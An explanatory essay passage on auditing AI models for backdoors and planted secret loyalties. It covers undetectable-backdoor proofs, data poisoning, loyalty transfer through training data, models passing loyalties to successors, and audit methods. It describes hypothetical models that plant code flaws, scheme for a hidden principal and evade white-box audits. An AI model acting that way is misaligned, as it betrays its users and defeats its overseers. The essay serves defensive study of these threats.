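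Open-1B has only 1.61 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, but size may not be the main obstacle to checking larger models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, so that it gives the same result each time. Fixing the order of calculations reduces speed. In one example the paper cites, from software that runs finished models, it slowed the main calculations by about 20%. But even if a company can repeat its own training exactly, outsiders can't check it without the training data and code, which most leading developers keep secret.

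Even a perfect replay proves only that the declared data and code produced the weights. If the declared data contains poisoned documents, every auditor will reproduce the backdoor. Open-1B's audit also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. A company would need equally complete records to audit the later stages.

### No clean copy to compare with or return to

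Wheeler's diverse double-compiling works because two untampered compilers, given the same source code, should end up producing identical files. Two untampered training runs that start from different random numbers will differ in almost every weight, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Auditors also have no equivalent of a chip's layout file to specify what each weight should be.

Backdoors are also harder to repair in AI models. Debian dealt with the XZ backdoor by going back to an older version. An AI developer can also return to an earlier saved copy of a model, but has to know when the poisoned data was introduced and then repeat all the training that followed. If the poisoned data was used in pretraining, this could mean starting again. If nobody has identified the poisoned documents, the new model may learn the same behavior from them.

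Withdrawing the model may not be enough either. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that plants subtle flaws whenever it recognises American software. The model's developer discovers this nine months after release. By then, banks, government agencies and military contractors are running code the model wrote, and they can't tell which parts are safe.

Further training is cheaper than training a new model from scratch, but it failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. In theory, an attacker can make a network completely immune to further training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that any neural network has a counterpart of similar size that gives exactly the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent estimates how a small change in each weight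 would affect the model's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce them. In the counterpart, changing any single weight has no effect, so gradient descent makes no adjustments. This would be hard to hide, because a developer who tried to teach the model anything new would notice that training did nothing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The same paper's best-known results concern detection. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to people the bank would have refused.

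In one version, the company adds a check for digital signatures to the model. The model treats part of each application as a possible signature for the rest, and if the signature is valid, it gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the key, no practical amount of testing will find even one application on which the original and altered models disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, exist. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. XZ's keyed backdoor used the same principle. But an auditor who took the bank's model apart might find the signature check, because this version isn't designed to hide it.

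A more worrying version also withstands a white-box audit. The company trains the model on the bank's own data with the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. These look like ordinary random numbers but contain a pattern that someone with the key can exploit, much as Dual_EC's constants looked ordinary to anyone who didn't know d. To detect the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve such problems efficiently. If they are right, an auditor with all the weights and training data still couldn't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

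Proof that the company ran the agreed program wouldn't help unless it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them together. Open-1B's approach would also leave a dishonest trainer much less freedom, because a fixed formula calculates each random number from a published seed.

This doesn't mean that anyone can hide such a backdoor in today's language models. The white-box proofs cover classifiers with one hidden layer, while language models have many. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs also require weights from a known random distribution, which a model no longer has after ordinary training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note as a weakness of the lattice version that someone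 without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those made with the key.

Bogdanov and his co-authors extend the idea to deeper networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish an altered model from an unaltered one. However, the first layer has to stay frozen at its random values. The key also only lets its holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is far less than making the model serve somebody's interests. Another team's method covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use.

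An insider who can only poison data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns entirely from examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If 5,000 examples are enough to teach the model the rule that separates them, a defender with 5,000 similar examples could run the same training and recover the rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

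This kind of poisoning can't create a lock as strong as the one in XZ. But a defender needs examples of the trigger at work to reconstruct it, and an auditor with only a general suspicion has none. Kaneko's proof doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't apply to an insider who can edit the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how one might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly, except that somebody has planted a wrong answer for 20 + 30. The user can pick a random number, say 7, and have the program add 7 to 20, subtract 7 from 30, and then add the results, 27 and 23. The answer is still 50, but the program never had to add 20 and 30.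 If the program is right most of the time, the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

The paper applies the idea to models whose correct answers lie close to certain mathematical forms, including linear formulas, polynomials and small decision trees. For these models, the right answer to one question can be worked out from the right answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Nobody knows a similar rule for political advice or computer code. Rewording a request wouldn't be an adequate substitute, since a model built to favor a politician could respond to the request's meaning however it was worded. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

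### A payload that can choose

The older backdoors did fixed things, such as producing predictable lottery numbers. A fully loyal model would choose its own actions, and could do something the person who planted the loyalty never thought of. So an auditor can't search for one particular harmful action.

People who study secret loyalties disagree about how hard it would be to plant one in a model. Some argue that it would take much more poisoned data than planting a simple trigger, because the model has to learn to serve its principal in unfamiliar situations and to judge when acting is too risky. They also expect the data to look more suspicious, since it would have to identify the principal and might include examples of secret scheming. Others reply that a large language model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so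 the poisoned data only has to connect that knowledge to a cue. They point to an experiment in which Owain Evans's research group trained a model on harmless-looking biographical details about Adolf Hitler. The model then answered as Hitler whenever a prompt asked for a particular format.

That experiment supports the reply only partly, because playing a famous character on cue is easier than pursuing someone's interests for months without getting caught. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against it, since their narrow loyalty needed far more training data than their simple backdoor. But they used one training method on fairly small models, and an attacker with better data might need less of it.

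The claim that the data would look suspicious is weaker. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every obvious reference to the country and trained another company's model on what remained. The second model still came to favor the UK. Nobody has shown that the same method can teach a model to scheme on a country's behalf, which is much more complicated than favoring it.

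A payload that makes its own choices is also less predictable for the attacker. Tipton could run his code and see exactly which numbers it produced. Someone who trains a loyalty into a model can't be sure it has learned the intended one, and one of Lamerton and Roger's models became loyal to a whole political camp. A loyal model might also have to evaluate on every request whether to act. That could leave signs in its internal activity even when it did nothing, much as XZ's backdoor slowed down logins unrelated to the attacker. This idea is so far only a suggestion for research.

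### Models that help train their successors

AI models now write much of the code at some AI companies, and they can produce training data, filter it and grade a new model's answers. A model with a secret loyalty could use this work to pass the loyalty on to new models. The loyalty might then survive after the company deleted the original poisoned data, as Thompson's backdoor survived after he removed it from the source code.

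Thompson's compiler automatically inserted an exact copy of its backdoor into new versions of itself. A model would have to pass on its loyalty by influencing its successor through code or data that other people can inspect, and the loyalty might weaken or change from one generation to the next. But Thompson's backdoor was fragile because it recognised only particular patterns in the source code, whereas a capable model could study a redesigned training process and adapt to it.

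A company could try to adapt Wheeler's second-compiler test to AI by training two successors, one with help from the suspect model and one with help from an independently trained model, and then comparing them. The successors' weights would differ even if the suspect model had no backdoor, so the company would have to compare their behavior. Suppose each successor answers 1,000 questions that involve choosing between politician A and a rival, and one picks A 600 times while the other picks A 500 times. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, but it could come from an innocent difference in the data that the two helpers produced.

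A comparison like this can identify a principal worth investigating, but it can't rule out bias or a hidden loyalty in either model. Even if the scores had matched, both models might have picked up the same bias from the same web pages, or none of the questions might have activated the loyalty.

### What makes a model easier to investigate

Puschner's team had to destroy the chips they examined, but an auditor can experiment freely on an exact copy of a model. All the copies have the same weights, so what the auditor learns from one applies to the others. The auditor can also erase each conversation and start again, while a human spy would become more careful after the first interview. But unlimited questions help only if the auditor knows what to ask. Lamerton and Roger's simple methods never detected the loyalty when the auditor didn't know the principal.

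Auditors can list the plausible principals, because only a limited number of people, companies and governments have both a motive and access to the training. A large company could afford to test 2,000 names, including every employee who could tamper with a model, but it would need many more tests if the loyalty also depends on unknown conditions. False alarms may be a bigger problem than cost, because even an unaltered model can give answers that look loyal. An auditor would therefore have to compare the results for each name with those for several similar names.

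A model that takes orders from its principal needs some way to recognise that principal, so auditors can try impersonating them. Impersonation won't work if the model follows those orders only after receiving a password that the auditors can't guess. If the model obeys whoever types the password, a list of possible principals won't help the auditors either.

Access to the model's internal activity is probably the defenders' greatest advantage, although the successful teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues also had the training data. If its assumptions hold, the lattice result rules out a test that catches every possible backdoor.

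Finally, an insider at one AI company usually has no access to its competitors, so different companies' models are unlikely to share a planted loyalty, and one model could check another's work. But companies train on many of the same web pages, so poisoned pages could affect several models at once, and a government might recruit insiders at more than one company. The checking model also has to recognise the problem, and a study by Lamerton and Roger gives some idea of how well this works. Lamerton and Roger used Anthropic's tools to examine altered versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tools were better at spotting poisoned training data than at exposing the planted loyalty through conversation.
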